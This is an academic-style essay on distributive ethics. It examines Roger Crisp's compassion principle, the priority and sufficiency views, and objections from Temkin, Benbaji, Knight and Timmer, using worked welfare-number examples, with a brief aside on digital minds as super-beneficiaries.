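# Compassion as the measure of enough: where priority for the worse off ends, and whose compassion decides

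## Equality, priority and having enough

Distributive ethics is the study of how benefits and burdens should be shared among people. One of its central disputes is whether the worse off should come first when there is something to give, and if so, why and up to what point. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Roger Crisp (2003) proposed that they should come first only until they reach the level of welfare at which an impartial spectator, an imagined observer with no favourites, would stop feeling compassion for them. He called this the compassion principle. He reached it by rejecting two better-known views, that equality is good in itself and that the worse off have priority at every level, and by extending a third, that what matters is having enough.

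Philosophers in this debate argue from small sets of numbers. Each number stands for one person's welfare, which means how well that person's life goes for the person who lives it. It does not stand for money: somebody with a fortune and a wretched life has a low number. The slip is easy to make, and Larry Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, a reply to Crisp, admits to having made it when he first read one of Crisp's examples. The numbers commit Crisp to no exact measure and to no particular theory of welfare, so a reader who thinks welfare consists in pleasure can use them, and so can one who thinks it consists in getting what one wants. They mainly have to carry comparisons. A life at 50 is much better than a life at 10 and much worse than a life at 90. (Adding the numbers up, as some of the views below require, assumes a bit more, namely that a unit of welfare is the same size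 in different people.)

Two pairs of outcomes from Crisp's article do most of the work. The totals here assume 1,000 people in each group.

| Outcome | Each person in group 1 | Each person in group 2 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 50 | 50 | 100,000 |
| Inequality | 10 | 90 | 100,000 |
| Levelled-down equality | 9 | 9 | 18,000 |
| Second inequality | 99 | 100 | 199,000 |

If nobody deserves to do better or worse than anybody else, and somebody can bring about either outcome in the first pair, which should they choose?

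A utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them. The two sums are equal, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either outcome, but many people think there is a strong case for 50/50. People are dissatisfied with the utilitarian answer in smaller cases too. Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* starts from an example of Thomas Nagel's, in which Nagel can give a larger benefit to one child or a smaller benefit to another who is worse off. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, though he allows that other considerations could outweigh the urgency. A utilitarian would consider only the size of the benefits and help the first child.

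### Equality and levelling down

Egalitarians have a direct reason to choose 50/50. Crisp defines egalitarianism as the view that one outcome is preferable to another insofar as it contains less undeserved inequality. Temkin, who holds the view, treats equality as the part of fairness concerned with how people fare compared with others. When somebody fares worse than others through no choice or fault of her own, that is typically unfair, and the unfairness makes the outcome worse. Temkin thinks deserved inequalities are not bad at all, and no egalitarian objects to inequalities such as there being more roaches than whales. He also thinks any reasonable egalitarian will be a pluralist, who values equality as one ideal among several and perhaps not the most important.

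The second pair in the table is the trouble. Everyone in the levelled-down outcome is at 9, and in the alternative everyone is at 99 or 100. The move to equality costs every single person at least 90 units and benefits nobody. Yet an egalitarian has to regard the outcome at 9 as better in one respect, because it is perfectly equal. This is the levelling-down objection. (Parfit gave it the name; opponents of equality had used the argument long before.)

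A pluralist can reply that 99/100 is still far better overall, since welfare matters too. Crisp accepts that a pluralist can say this but thinks it misses the point, because he finds it hard to believe that there is *any* reason to prefer the outcome at 9. He traces this reaction to a principle he calls the welfarist restriction, which applies to choices where the same people will exist whatever happens. The principle says that if a feature of an outcome leaves someone undeservedly worse off, that feature can count in the outcome's favour only to the extent that it makes someone else better off. Perfect equality at 9 fails this test because it harms everyone and benefits no one.

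Temkin disputes the restriction, holding that fairness can matter even where it is good for no one, and an egalitarian can say this without contradiction. Parfit later judged, in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive, since it is not absurd to call universal misery better in one way. That seems about right. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to accept that implication, and people differ over whether it is acceptable. Crisp's second argument, a speculation that the idea of comparative fairness grew out of envy spread by sympathy, is much weaker. Temkin finds it deeply implausible, because people sympathise with a complaint only if they already think it reasonable, and Crisp himself calls it a mere hypothesis.

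Crisp is more persuasive on why equality looks attractive. Anya has had a miserable childhood and Bikhu a wonderful one, through no doing of their own. Somebody has one holiday in Disneyland to give away, and both children would enjoy it equally. There is surely a case for giving it to Anya. But a person can think so without thinking that the gap between the children is bad in itself, or that there is any reason to spoil Bikhu's childhood to match. Crisp suspects that some of the appeal of egalitarianism comes from confusing it with the more modest thought that it can matter who is worse off when there is something to give out.

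### Priority at every level

The priority view, in Parfit's formulation, holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike egalitarianism, it does not depend on comparisons between people. A prioritarian gives extra weight to helping a person whose well-being is at 10 because 10 is a low level, and would give the same weight if nobody else existed.

Crisp illustrates this with a schedule of weights. Raising a person from level 1 to level 2 has a moral value of 100, from 2 to 3 a value of 99, and so on down to a value of 1 for the step from 100 to 101. In the first pair, moving from 10/90 to 50/50 raises each person in the first group forty steps, with weights from 91 down to 52, which total 2,860. Each person in the second group drops forty steps, with weights from 12 up to 51, which total 1,260. The gain is more than twice the loss, even though one group gains as much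 welfare as the other loses, so a prioritarian chooses 50/50. In the second pair, everyone loses by the move to 9, so a prioritarian has no gain to weigh against the loss. The view therefore supports equality in the case where equality looked right, and avoids the levelling-down objection.

Priority for the worse off also never stops. On the same schedule, a unit of welfare has a value of 2 if it goes to a person at 99 and 1 if it goes to a person at 100. The ratio depends on the numbers Crisp happened to pick, but on any version of the view as Parfit states it, the person at 99 has some extra claim, even though both people have superb lives. A prioritarian has to accept that there is a reason, however slight, to put that person first. People who reject this are moving toward the sufficiency view.

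### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt gave the sufficiency view its best-known statement in his 1987 article *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. He argued that economic equality has no moral importance in itself, and that what matters is that everyone should have enough money. He called this the doctrine of sufficiency. In a passage that Liam Shields reproduces in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), Frankfurt explains that a person has enough money if he is content, or if it would be reasonable for him to be content, with having no more than he has. This does not mean that more money would be useless or harmful to him. He may also still be unhappy, but he cannot reasonably blame his unhappiness on a shortage of money.

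Paula Casal, a critic of the view, later separated two claims within it. Her "positive thesis" is that it is important for people to live above some threshold, free from deprivation. Her "negative thesis" is that certain further distributive requirements are irrelevant. Few people dispute the positive thesis, and a prioritarian can accept most of it. People disagree about the negative thesis because it implies that a person above the threshold has no special claim over somebody who is better off still. Shields defends a milder view. He thinks a sufficiency principle needs to claim only that there are weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that once they have enough, the reasons for benefiting them further change in kind.

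Temkin complains that Frankfurt mostly attacks a straw man, since egalitarians grant that inequality of money doesn't matter in itself. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to Crisp, who extends Frankfurt's doctrine from money to welfare, where egalitarians do think inequality matters.

Applying Frankfurt's doctrine to welfare instead of money makes it more pressing to settle how much is enough and who decides. Frankfurt's standard is reasonable contentment, and Chung, in *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), points out that this standard may differ from person to person, depending on their aims and circumstances. That may be adequate for money, but it does not establish at what level of welfare a person stops having a special claim on others, or whose idea of "reasonable" counts. Richard Arneson, whom Crisp quotes, could not see how anyone could pick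 out a unique level, or even a broad thick line, and call it enough.

A sufficiency view is incomplete without a defensible threshold, because its verdict on the first pair of outcomes depends on where the threshold is set. If it is 30, the people at 10 fall below it and nobody at 50 does, so the view favours 50/50. If it is 5, everybody has enough in both outcomes, so the view gives no reason to prefer either. If it is 60, and the view is combined with a rule of getting as many people over the threshold as possible (philosophers call this headcount sufficientarianism), it favours 10/90, because 1,000 people have enough there and nobody does at 50/50.

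### The spectator and compassion

For Crisp, the compassion that decides is that of an impartial spectator, a figure he takes from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759. Smith wanted to explain how people judge their own conduct. He thought they have to step back and look at themselves as a fair and impartial onlooker would, which he describes as dividing himself into two persons, a judge and a person judged. This takes imagination. When our brother is on the rack, Smith writes, we cannot sense what he suffers, and we get some idea of it only by picturing ourselves in his place. The exercise also corrects for self-interest, because Smith thinks people can properly compare their own interests with other people's only by consulting this "judge within". Crisp uses the spectator more broadly, to rank whole outcomes. His spectator enters into the situation of everyone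 affected and favours nobody, though Crisp is well aware that a spectator with a different character would produce a different ranking.

The choice depends on the spectator's character. A benevolent spectator is concerned for anyone's good at any level of welfare. This spectator is indifferent between 50/50 and 10/90, as a utilitarian is, because a unit of welfare counts the same whoever gets it. Philosophers have long used a benevolent spectator to argue for utilitarianism. Crisp thinks a truly virtuous spectator would care more about people the worse off they are. He calls this virtue compassion, and a spectator who has it chooses 50/50.

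Compassion was the narrower word in the eighteenth century too. Smith uses "pity" and "compassion" for fellow-feeling with the sorrow of others, and "sympathy" for fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy. But he also thinks people can feel compassion for someone who feels no sorrow. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, but onlookers still pity him, because they consider what they would feel if they were reduced to his state and could somehow still see it clearly. They are responding to his situation, whatever his mood. Crisp needs something like this, since in his theory compassion responds to how badly off someone is and is tied to a lack. Because a lack can end, while there is nearly always some further good that benevolence could wish a person, compassion looks like a candidate for marking where "enough" begins.

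Ordinary compassion is wider than Crisp's restricted sense of the word. As Temkin notes, people feel compassion for someone with an excellent life who has lost a loved one or been treated unfairly. He grants Crisp the restricted sense anyway, because changing the label doesn't settle whether there can be a reason to put a worse-off person first when both people have good enough lives.

These examples all concern people whose lives fall within the human range. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) argue that the welfare of AI systems could fall far outside it. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and they describe nine routes to such beings. A digital mind might run so fast that it lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, or it might feel intense pleasure without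 the boredom that dulls human pleasures. It might also need far fewer resources than a human. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when resources are scarce. A simple utilitarian would transfer everything to them and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise, and suggest that such a world would be so rich that even 0.01% of its resources might give humans 90% or more of what they could want. If AI beings did come to live far better than humans, a prioritarian would give extra weight to humans as the worse off, at whatever level they lived, though large enough gains to the AI beings could still outweigh it. On Crisp's view, humans below the threshold would have absolute priority over everyone above it, but humans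 above it would have no special claim, however much better the AI beings' lives were. Crisp raised a version of this problem in 2003, when he asked whether a spectator who knew of trillions of beings far better off than anyone on this planet might set the threshold much higher.

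## The compassion principle and what it requires

Crisp arrives at the compassion principle by testing three versions of the priority view and finding a counterexample to each. The principle keeps part of each version he rejects, and most objections to it concern one of those parts.

### Three versions of priority

The simplest version gives the worst-off person absolute priority, so that no benefit to anybody else, however large, can outweigh a benefit to her. Crisp develops it from a suggestion by Thomas Nagel. We look at each outcome from each person's point of view, and choose the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. We don't add these points of view together, so it makes no difference how many people would gain from a different choice.

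| Outcome | Worst-off person | Each of 1,000 people in group 1 | Each of 1,000 people in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 8.9 | 9.1 | 100 |
| Help the worst-off person | 9 | 9.1 | 100 |
| Help group 1 | 8.9 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the worst-off person is in quite serious pain but could still enjoy a chocolate, and everyone in group 1 is in almost as much pain. Absolute priority requires giving her the chocolate. She gains 0.1, while 1,000 people who could each have gained 90.9 stay in pain. Crisp thinks this is almost as absurd as levelling down, and that seems right.

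He then considers a weighted version, which counts the size of the benefits and the number of people as well as how badly off the people are. His weights fall from 100 to 1, so one extra unit for a person at level 1 has a value of 100. Two extra units for a person at level 2 have a value of 99 plus 98, or 197, so the larger benefit takes priority. But one extra unit each for two people at level 1 has a value of 200, which is higher still. In the chocolate case, this version favors the 1,000 people in group 1 by a wide margin.

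The weighted view runs into trouble when the well off far outnumber the badly off. In one example, ten people are at level 1 and 15,000 are at level 98. We can relieve the pain of the ten, raising each to 51, or give each of the 15,000 a really good chocolate, raising each to 99. Raising one of the ten takes fifty steps, with weights from 100 down to 51 that add up to 3,775, so helping all ten has a value of 37,750. Each chocolate has a value of only 3, but 15,000 of them add up to 45,000. The weighted view therefore requires handing out the chocolates and leaving the ten people in pain.

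Changing the weights only changes how many chocolates it takes. A utilitarian, who uses no weights, would switch to the chocolates once there were 501 rich people. On Crisp's schedule, the switch comes at 12,584. A steeper schedule would raise the number further, but as long as every chocolate adds the same amount, some number of chocolates will be enough.

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden (2010) prove a general result behind this in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*. Suppose someone denies that a tiny gain to sufficiently many well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. Suppose she also accepts replication invariance, which says roughly that copying everybody in two distributions the same number of times should not change which is better. She then has to accept maximin, the rule that gives full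 priority to the worst off even when a tiny gain to them means large losses for any number of well-off people. The obvious way out of the pain-relief case therefore leads back to the chocolate case.

In Crisp's third version, which he owes to Jeff McMahan, the number of beneficiaries matters less the better off they are. The first chocolate still adds 3, the second somewhat less, the third even less, and the sum never reaches 37,750. Crisp objects to this version with the Beverly Hills case, in which we have fine wine to give to one of two groups.

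| Outcome | Each of 10 Rich | Each of 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 80 | 90 |
| Lafite 1982 for the Rich | 82 | 90 |
| Latour 1982 for the Super-rich | 80 | 92 |

In *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, his reply to Temkin, Crisp (2003) concedes that the two groups' names wrongly suggest money. He also says that the groups make up the whole population of their world, so there is nobody poorer to help. We can imagine being a god who can rain cases of wine on one group or the other, with enough wine to make the benefit nontrivial.

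Crisp calculates the value of the wine for the Rich as 390, using weights of 20 and 19 for the two steps. His own table gives weights of 21 and 20, which makes the value 410, but the error doesn't affect his argument. He then supposes that somebody discounts numbers so heavily that two units each for 10,000 Super-rich people add up to less than two units each for ten Rich people. The Rich would then get the wine, which he finds absurd. He concludes that once people reach a certain level, priority for the worse off disappears altogether.

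This is too quick, because a prioritarian doesn't have to discount numbers that heavily. She could say that benefits to people this well off never add up to more than 3,000, however many people receive them. That is less than the 3,775 assigned to relieving one poor person's pain, but far more than 410, so the ten people get their pain relief and the Super-rich get their wine. Crisp's conclusion therefore has to rest on a claim he makes almost in passing, that there would be no reason to favour the Rich even if the two groups were the same size and gained the same amount. On his schedule, benefits to ten Rich people would outweigh equal benefits to ten Super-rich people by 410 to 210. Anyone who sees no reason to prefer the Rich thinks that priority has run out by level 80, whatever he thinks about adding up benefits. This claim rests on an intuition that Temkin, for one, does not share.

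Reactions also seem to depend on whether the two groups live together. In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa (2024) first treats them as one society, in which a tenth of one per cent of the population is noticeably worse off through no fault of its own. He thinks the Rich then have some priority, though the larger number of Super-rich may outweigh it. If the groups live in separate worlds, he would send the wine to the Super-rich. The second version is a better test of the priority view, because that view is not comparative. Cholewa's verdict there supports Crisp only a little, because he keeps the numbers at 10 Rich and 10,000 Super-rich, and an ordinary prioritarian would also send the wine to the 10,000.

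### The rule

Crisp states the compassion principle in three clauses, which come to this:

1. Benefits to people below the threshold at which compassion enters have absolute priority.
2. Below the threshold, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, the more of them there are, and the greater the benefit.
3. Above the threshold nobody has priority, and the same goes for cases in which the only benefits at stake below it are trivial.

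The first clause takes absolute priority away from the single worst-off person and gives it to everyone below a line. The second applies the weighted priority view only to people below that line, and the third is the lesson Crisp draws from Beverly Hills. If we put the threshold at 50, all the cases come out as he wants. In the chocolate case, the worst-off person and group 1 are both below 50, so the second clause applies and group 1 gets help. In the pain-relief case, only the ten poor people are below it, so they come first however many chocolates are on offer. In Beverly Hills, everyone is above it, so the Rich have no special claim. Thresholds of 10 and 80 would give the same results, so the cases that lead Crisp to the rule do very little to determine where the line goes.

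Without the exception for trivial benefits, giving one chocolate to somebody just below the line would take priority over any benefit to the people above it, and the counterexample that defeated absolute priority would apply here too. Crisp justifies the exception on the ground that compassion applies only to nontrivial benefits, but he gives no test for telling trivial benefits from nontrivial ones.

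Crisp also deliberately leaves open what should happen above the threshold. He calls utilitarianism one plausible view there, but says that basing distribution on compassion below the line implies nothing about distribution above it. Some readers go further than this. Cholewa takes him to be a classical utilitarian about choices among people who all have enough, and Yitzhak Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006), adds a utilitarian clause when restating the rule. Crisp gives them some reason to, since he says of Beverly Hills that only utilities matter at that level. Still, somebody could accept the compassion principle and think that people above the line should simply keep whatever they have fairly acquired, because the rule excludes only priority for the worse off among them.

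The wording leaves open how to treat benefits that cross the threshold. If the threshold is 25 and somebody could go from 24 to 90, absolute priority might attach to the whole gain or only to the first unit. Read literally, the clause covers any benefit to a person below the threshold, including all of this gain. But compassion, as Crisp understands it, is a response to a lack, so it would be strange to give the last forty units absolute priority.

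### One person at 22

Crisp gives the hardest case for the first clause. The threshold is 25, and a gain of two units is nontrivial. One person is at 22 and a group of others is at 26. We can raise the one person to 24 or raise everybody in the group to 100. The compassion principle requires helping the one person, no matter how many people are in the group. If the group has a thousand people, they go without a total of 74,000 units of welfare so that she can gain two, which still leaves her below the threshold.

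Crisp replies that this may be less implausible than it looks once we appreciate that the threshold is the point at which compassion no longer applies, so there is a special reason to help the person at 22 that doesn't apply to people at 26. He may be right, but a special reason may still be outweighed, and Crisp offers no further argument that this one can't be. His own schedule of weights gives a value of 157 to raising her from 22 to 24, and 2,849 to raising just one member of the group from 26 to 100.

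The problem gets worse if we move the group down a little. With the others at 24 instead of 26, everyone is below the threshold and the second clause applies. Raising one of them to 100 now has a value of 3,002, so it takes priority over helping the person at 22. (If only the unit up to the threshold counts, three of them are needed to outweigh her claim.) So one person at 24 can outweigh her claim, even though a billion people at 26 cannot. Prioritarianism avoids such results because it holds that a small difference in how well off people are makes only a small difference to how much their benefits matter.

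In Crisp's other test case, everyone is below the line. One person, at level 1, is in a torture chamber, and several thousand others, at level 20, have migraines. We can either free the first person, raising her to 20, or cure all the migraines, raising each of the others to 21. The worry is that the second clause gives weight to numbers, so with enough migraines we would have to leave her to be tortured. Crisp answers that this assumes a particular weighting of numbers. Under the principle, level, numbers and size of benefit all matter, but their weights are not specified, so it is consistent with giving size enough weight that we may free the tortured person.

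That is a fair answer to the objection, but it conflicts with the schedule he used against the weighted priority view. On that schedule, freeing her has a value of 1,729 and curing a migraine has a value of 81, so curing 22 people's migraines would outweigh freeing her. To avoid this, he has to drop the schedule and give large benefits extra weight. A prioritarian can do the same in the case of the 15,000 chocolates, where each of the ten poor people stood to gain fifty units and each of the rich people only one.

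Benbaji thinks people reject the chocolates partly because the ten are badly off, as any prioritarian would say, and partly because relief from serious pain is a large benefit and a chocolate is a small one. On his account, the number of people who benefit can outweigh the size of the benefit, but size matters more. He tests the idea on 100,000 young people who are dying of the same disease. With the same resources we can either cure one of them, who will live a normal life while the rest die within two days, or give all of them one very pleasant day. Those days add up to about 274 years, which Benbaji stipulates is the larger total. He would still cure the one person. A threshold cannot explain this judgement, because all 100,000 are below any sensible threshold. If he is right, the pain-relief case does not support an absolute rule, since concern for the size of benefits explains it just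 as well.

Benbaji has another case aimed directly at the first clause. We can share some very good chocolate among a large group of badly off people, who will each get a tiny but nontrivial pleasure from it, or give it all to a great artist whose life already goes very well. The chocolate would somehow bring the artist to perfection, and he would paint something like the Sistine Chapel, but he would gain less welfare than the others would in total. The compassion principle requires giving the chocolate to the badly off, but Benbaji thinks it obvious that the artist's gain might be important enough to come first.

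The Michelangelo case is vivid, but it involves more than the artist's own gain. The Sistine Chapel has been good for a great many other people, and it may be valuable apart from being good for anybody. Readers who want the artist to have the chocolate could be responding to either of these. Benbaji considers the complaint that these are perfectionist reasons and have nothing to do with justice. He replies that priority and sufficiency views are forms of weighted utilitarianism, so their defenders can't separate reasons of justice from reasons of utility. That deals with part of the complaint, but it doesn't isolate the artist's own gain. Crisp's case of the person at 22 makes the same point against absolute priority without this problem.

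### How high is the line?

Benbaji's most damaging argument concerns the height of the threshold. He distinguishes between weak and strong sufficiency views. On a weak view, priority shrinks as people approach the threshold and reaches zero there, so someone just below it has only a slightly stronger claim than someone just above it. On a strong view, priority drops suddenly at the threshold. Crisp's view is among the strongest, because priority drops from absolute to none.

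Both kinds face the objection that someone barely above the threshold, living moderately well, has no priority over someone in bliss. The natural response is to raise the threshold until the objection is no longer convincing. If the threshold is 25, a person at 26 has no special claim over a person at 100, which is difficult to accept. If it is 80, the comparison is between people at 81 and 100, and many readers will be happy to say that neither has priority.

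A defender of the weak view can stop there, but Crisp can't, because a line at 80 gives somebody at 78 who could gain two units absolute priority over any number of people at 81 who could each gain nineteen. She has this priority even though she is nearly as well off as the Rich of Beverly Hills. Crisp uses a single line both to grant absolute priority and to end all priority. The first is most credible when the line is low, so that the people below it are in a terrible state, and the second when the line is high, so that the people above it are doing splendidly.

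His other commitments push it higher. He thinks compassion continues after needs are met, and would favour at least some transfers from the rich to a poor group whose basic and nonbasic needs were already met. So he cannot confine absolute priority to people in desperate want, where it would be easiest to defend. Nor can he appeal to the spectator's compassion to make the absolute verdicts easier to accept, Benbaji adds, because he has shaped that compassion to track what is just, so using it to prove a disputed verdict just would be circular.

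Weak sufficiency escapes the dilemma and keeps the conclusion Crisp wanted from the Beverly Hills case. Compassion can end at some level without being overriding below it. It could fade as people become better off, as a prioritarian's concern does, but reach zero sooner. This seems the more natural picture of compassion, since Crisp's own spectator feels more of it the worse off someone is.

### Four charges of excess

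Carl Knight (2021) argues more systematically against absolute priority in *Enough is too much*. He grants that some threshold has moral significance in its own right, and sets his at 100. But he rejects the claim that bringing people up to the threshold, or as near to it as possible, comes before every other distributive goal.

| Charge | Outcome that absolute priority rules out | Outcome that it requires |
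|---|---|---|
| Size of benefits | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of people | Ten at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Saints at 200, sinners at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 |

In the first comparison, one person goes without 100 units so that another can gain one. Crisp could call the gain from 99 to 100 trivial, and then his rule would not require it. Knight replies that the difference between a trivial benefit and a nontrivial one may be very small. As a benefit grows, at some point an infinitesimal increase takes it from having almost no weight to outweighing any amount of benefit above the line. The exception for trivial benefits removes the silliest cases but adds a second sharp line to the principle.

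The second comparison differs from the first only in having more people on the losing side, and Knight points out that we can increase their number to billions. He expects sufficientarians to answer that we shouldn't simply add up benefits across people. They can cite Thomas Scanlon's example of a man suffering electric shocks in a television transmitter room, whom we can rescue only by interrupting a World Cup final. Most people think we should rescue him, however many viewers there are. Knight thinks the example is misleading, partly because we know who the victim is while the viewers are anonymous. He offers instead the example of replacing an old airport terminal, which will give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and pleasanter surroundings but will probably cause a handful of serious injuries among the builders. Knight thinks we may replace the terminal, even though repairing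 it would cause no serious injuries.

One can resist the airport example, since each builder faces only a small risk and has agreed to it. But sufficientarians gain little by resisting, because the transmitter room example does not support their view. In that example, many small benefits compete with one large benefit, whereas in Knight's comparison ten people each go without 100 units so that one person can gain a single unit. Someone who refuses on principle to add up small benefits still has every reason to help the ten.

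The charge about desert uses a case in which saints and sinners begin with the same abilities. The saints work tirelessly at socially useful jobs, while the sinners lounge around or, in Knight's more extreme version, burn down their own houses. The saints deserve to be at 200 and the sinners at 90. An absolute rule requires the outcome in which the saints have half of what they deserve and the sinners have more than twice what they deserve, because it is the only one in which everybody has enough.

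This is an objection to the compassion principle as written, which has no clause about desert. It is less clearly an objection to Crisp, who set desert aside when he introduced his examples and doubts that it is a sound idea. In his reply to Temkin, Crisp says that the spectator might feel less compassion, or even none, for a man who is badly off through his own choice. A spectator like that would not put the sinners ahead of everyone else. But the rule would then depend on a prior judgement about what people have brought on themselves, and a person's level of welfare would no longer settle whether he has priority.

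In the last comparison, one person goes from 99 to 100, another drops from 200 to 100, and a third rises from 200 to 300. The totals are almost the same, 499 and 500. Knight thinks the first distribution is plainly fairer, and by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, the second is about twice as unequal. This should trouble a sufficientarian who cares about equality or priority among people with enough, because under her rule she can't consider those values while anyone is even one unit short. Crisp doesn't care about either value above the threshold, so Knight would first have to change Crisp's mind about the Beverly Hills case to persuade him here.

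### Weights and more than one line

Knight suggests that sufficientarians keep the threshold but give up absolute priority. They would give heavy weight to providing enough, and balance it against the total amount of benefit, the position of the worse off, and what people are responsible for. He illustrates a difficulty for this "weighted sufficientarianism" with a crude version. If the threshold is 100, and each unit of welfare below it counts for 101 and each unit above it for 1, two people at 100 have a weighted total of 20,200, while one person at 200 and one at 99 have 20,199. The weighted rule therefore favours the first outcome, as absolute priority does, and would do so at any weight over 100. A defender has to justify a particular weight, as well as the location of the threshold and the rate at which priority changes with welfare, whereas a prioritarian has to justify only that rate.

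Benbaji proposes several thresholds, with absolute priority at none of them. He names three: below the lowest, a human being is no longer a person; the middle one separates suffering from its absence; and above the highest, every further small benefit is a luxury. Helping someone matters more the more thresholds she is below, and the size of the benefit always counts. If a pill could either raise one person's day from –1, which is painful, to 0 or raise another's from 0 to 10, Benbaji gives it to the person in pain. If it would instead raise the first person's day from 0 to 1, her claim gets no extra weight. This avoids the absurdities of absolute priority, but Benbaji also holds that two people between the same two thresholds have no priority over each other, however far apart they are. Someone who has only just escaped suffering therefore has no special claim over someone just below the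 luxury threshold, which is hardly easier to believe than Crisp's claim about the person at 26.

Dick Timmer (2022), in *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, replies to Knight with a view that goes further toward solving the problem of height. The view sets a low threshold, above which people can, for example, meet their basic needs, and a high one, above which they have more than enough for a very good life. Benefits to people below the low threshold have absolute priority only over benefits to people above the high one. In every other comparison across a threshold, benefits to people below it get extra weight, but large enough benefits to enough people above it can outweigh them.

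If his lines are at 25 and 80, the ten people at level 1 get their pain relief however many chocolates are at stake, because the people at 98 are above the high line. The person at 22 no longer automatically takes priority over the group at 26, who are between the lines and have an enormous amount to gain. Crisp used a single line for two purposes, but here each purpose has its own line, which can be set at the level that suits it.

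Timmer accepts that some hard cases remain. A minor but nontrivial gain to one person below the low threshold would still come before an extra year of excellent life for each of a billion people above the high threshold. He thinks sufficientarians should accept this result, and adds that such choices hardly ever arise, since hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty while only about 295,000 people in 2020 had fortunes of more than 30 million dollars. But on a view like Crisp's the thresholds are levels of welfare, not wealth, and there may be many more people with very good lives than there are people with 30 million dollars. Timmer also considers a vindictive person below the low threshold who releases a chemical that takes a year off the life of everyone above the high one. He asks whether we must give this person a brief pleasant smell before we restore the lost years, and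 borrows Crisp's exception to answer that the smell is too trivial to count.

A more serious problem is that his comparisons may be inconsistent. Suppose we can either raise one person from 22 to 24, raise a large group from 40 to 60, or raise a vast group from 85 to 95. If the large group is large enough, helping it is better than helping the one person. If the vast group is vast enough, helping it is better than helping the large group. Yet helping the one person must be better than helping the vast group, because that priority is absolute. Each option is worse than one of the others, so the view gives us no way to choose. Timmer could avoid this by capping the total weight of benefits above the high line. Benefits to the vast group could then outweigh only gains to the middle group that are too small to outweigh the claim of the person at 22. But he would then be adopting McMahan's suggestion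 for repairing the priority view, which Crisp introduced the Beverly Hills case to defeat.

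## Whose compassion: the spectator's or ours

In his reply, Temkin took the compassion principle to concern our own compassion, so that one person has priority over another only if her situation calls for more of it from us. Crisp answered that he had never meant our compassion. He wanted to find out what people have a just claim to, and he used the spectator as a heuristic for answering that question. The spectator feels "theorized" compassion, which is the ordinary virtue reshaped so that it tracks just claims.

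Given this answer, nobody can refute the principle just by pointing to a well-off person whom they pity. But if our ordinary feelings can't count against the principle, Crisp needs some other reason to think that the spectator's feelings support it.

### Reshaping an ordinary virtue

Crisp makes his first change by analogy with benevolence. In daily life, a benevolent person helps friends and neighbours. Utilitarians remove the partiality from this trait to get their benevolent spectator, and Crisp sees nothing incoherent in doing the same with compassion. Ordinary compassionate people respond most strongly to suffering they witness and to the troubles of those close to them, whereas the spectator responds equally to equal hardship, wherever it occurs.

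Some good reasons for this change don't depend on any view about distribution. The blog post *The Moral Value of Compassion* (2018), on A Philosopher's Take, credits Crisp with one of them, a worry about whom we happen to feel compassion for. A famine victim's claim to food is no weaker because nobody has seen her photograph, and a prioritarian or a utilitarian could accept that as easily as a sufficientarian.

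The other change is harder to justify. Crisp imagines somebody who is well above the threshold but has quite a severe headache, and asks whether the spectator would feel compassion for her and want her to have a painkiller. An ordinary compassionate person certainly would. Crisp answers that, within a theory, we can treat this concern as "mere" benevolence and keep the word "compassion" for giving special weight to the interests of people who are badly off.

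What we call the concern matters only when somebody else could use the resources. Suppose the threshold is 50, and the painkiller would raise the woman with the headache from 90 to 92. For the same money, somebody at 95 could have wine that would raise him to 98. She has no priority over him, so if the spectator follows benevolence above the threshold, the spectator will buy the wine because it brings the larger gain.

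Benbaji objects that Crisp treats two similar reactions in opposite ways. Most people don't mind whether fine wine goes to the rich or the super-rich. Many also think that sparing a super-rich person pain matters more than giving good chocolate to the badly off. Crisp relies on our lack of compassion in the wine case, but says that our compassion in the pain case doesn't track justice. Benbaji thinks Crisp should explain the difference, and that seems right.

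Two more of Crisp's examples make the headache even harder to classify. In one, Rich is usually at 100, but a very bad headache has put her at 10 today. Poor is always at 10. A spare cinema ticket would raise either by one unit for the moment, and Crisp thinks compassion favours Poor. In the other, Rich is dying painfully over several days. Her life as a whole is at 100, but she is now at 5, and pain relief would bring her to 25. The same money would raise Poor from 30 to 31 for the rest of his life. Here Crisp thinks compassion favours Rich.

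So even theorized compassion can extend to somebody with a superb life if she is suffering badly enough now. The woman with the headache is well above the threshold if we assess her whole life, but may be far below it if we assess only today. Crisp says that we need both kinds of assessment and that present suffering is particularly salient. He gives no rule for combining them, so it is unclear whether a bad headache calls for compassion or benevolence.

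### John and the falling branch

Temkin's own test compares two versions of a case in which John is much worse off than Judy. In the first, John made a free and fully informed choice against his own judgement and deserved the consequences, although he now deeply regrets it and would never do it again. In the second, a tree limb fell on him while he was out for a walk. John is equally miserable in both, and Temkin feels a strong pull to help him in both. But if helping John would use up money that would otherwise go to a worthy charity, Temkin might help him only in the second. He concludes that something besides compassion must be at work, and he thinks it is fairness, since millions of people go for walks without a branch falling on them.

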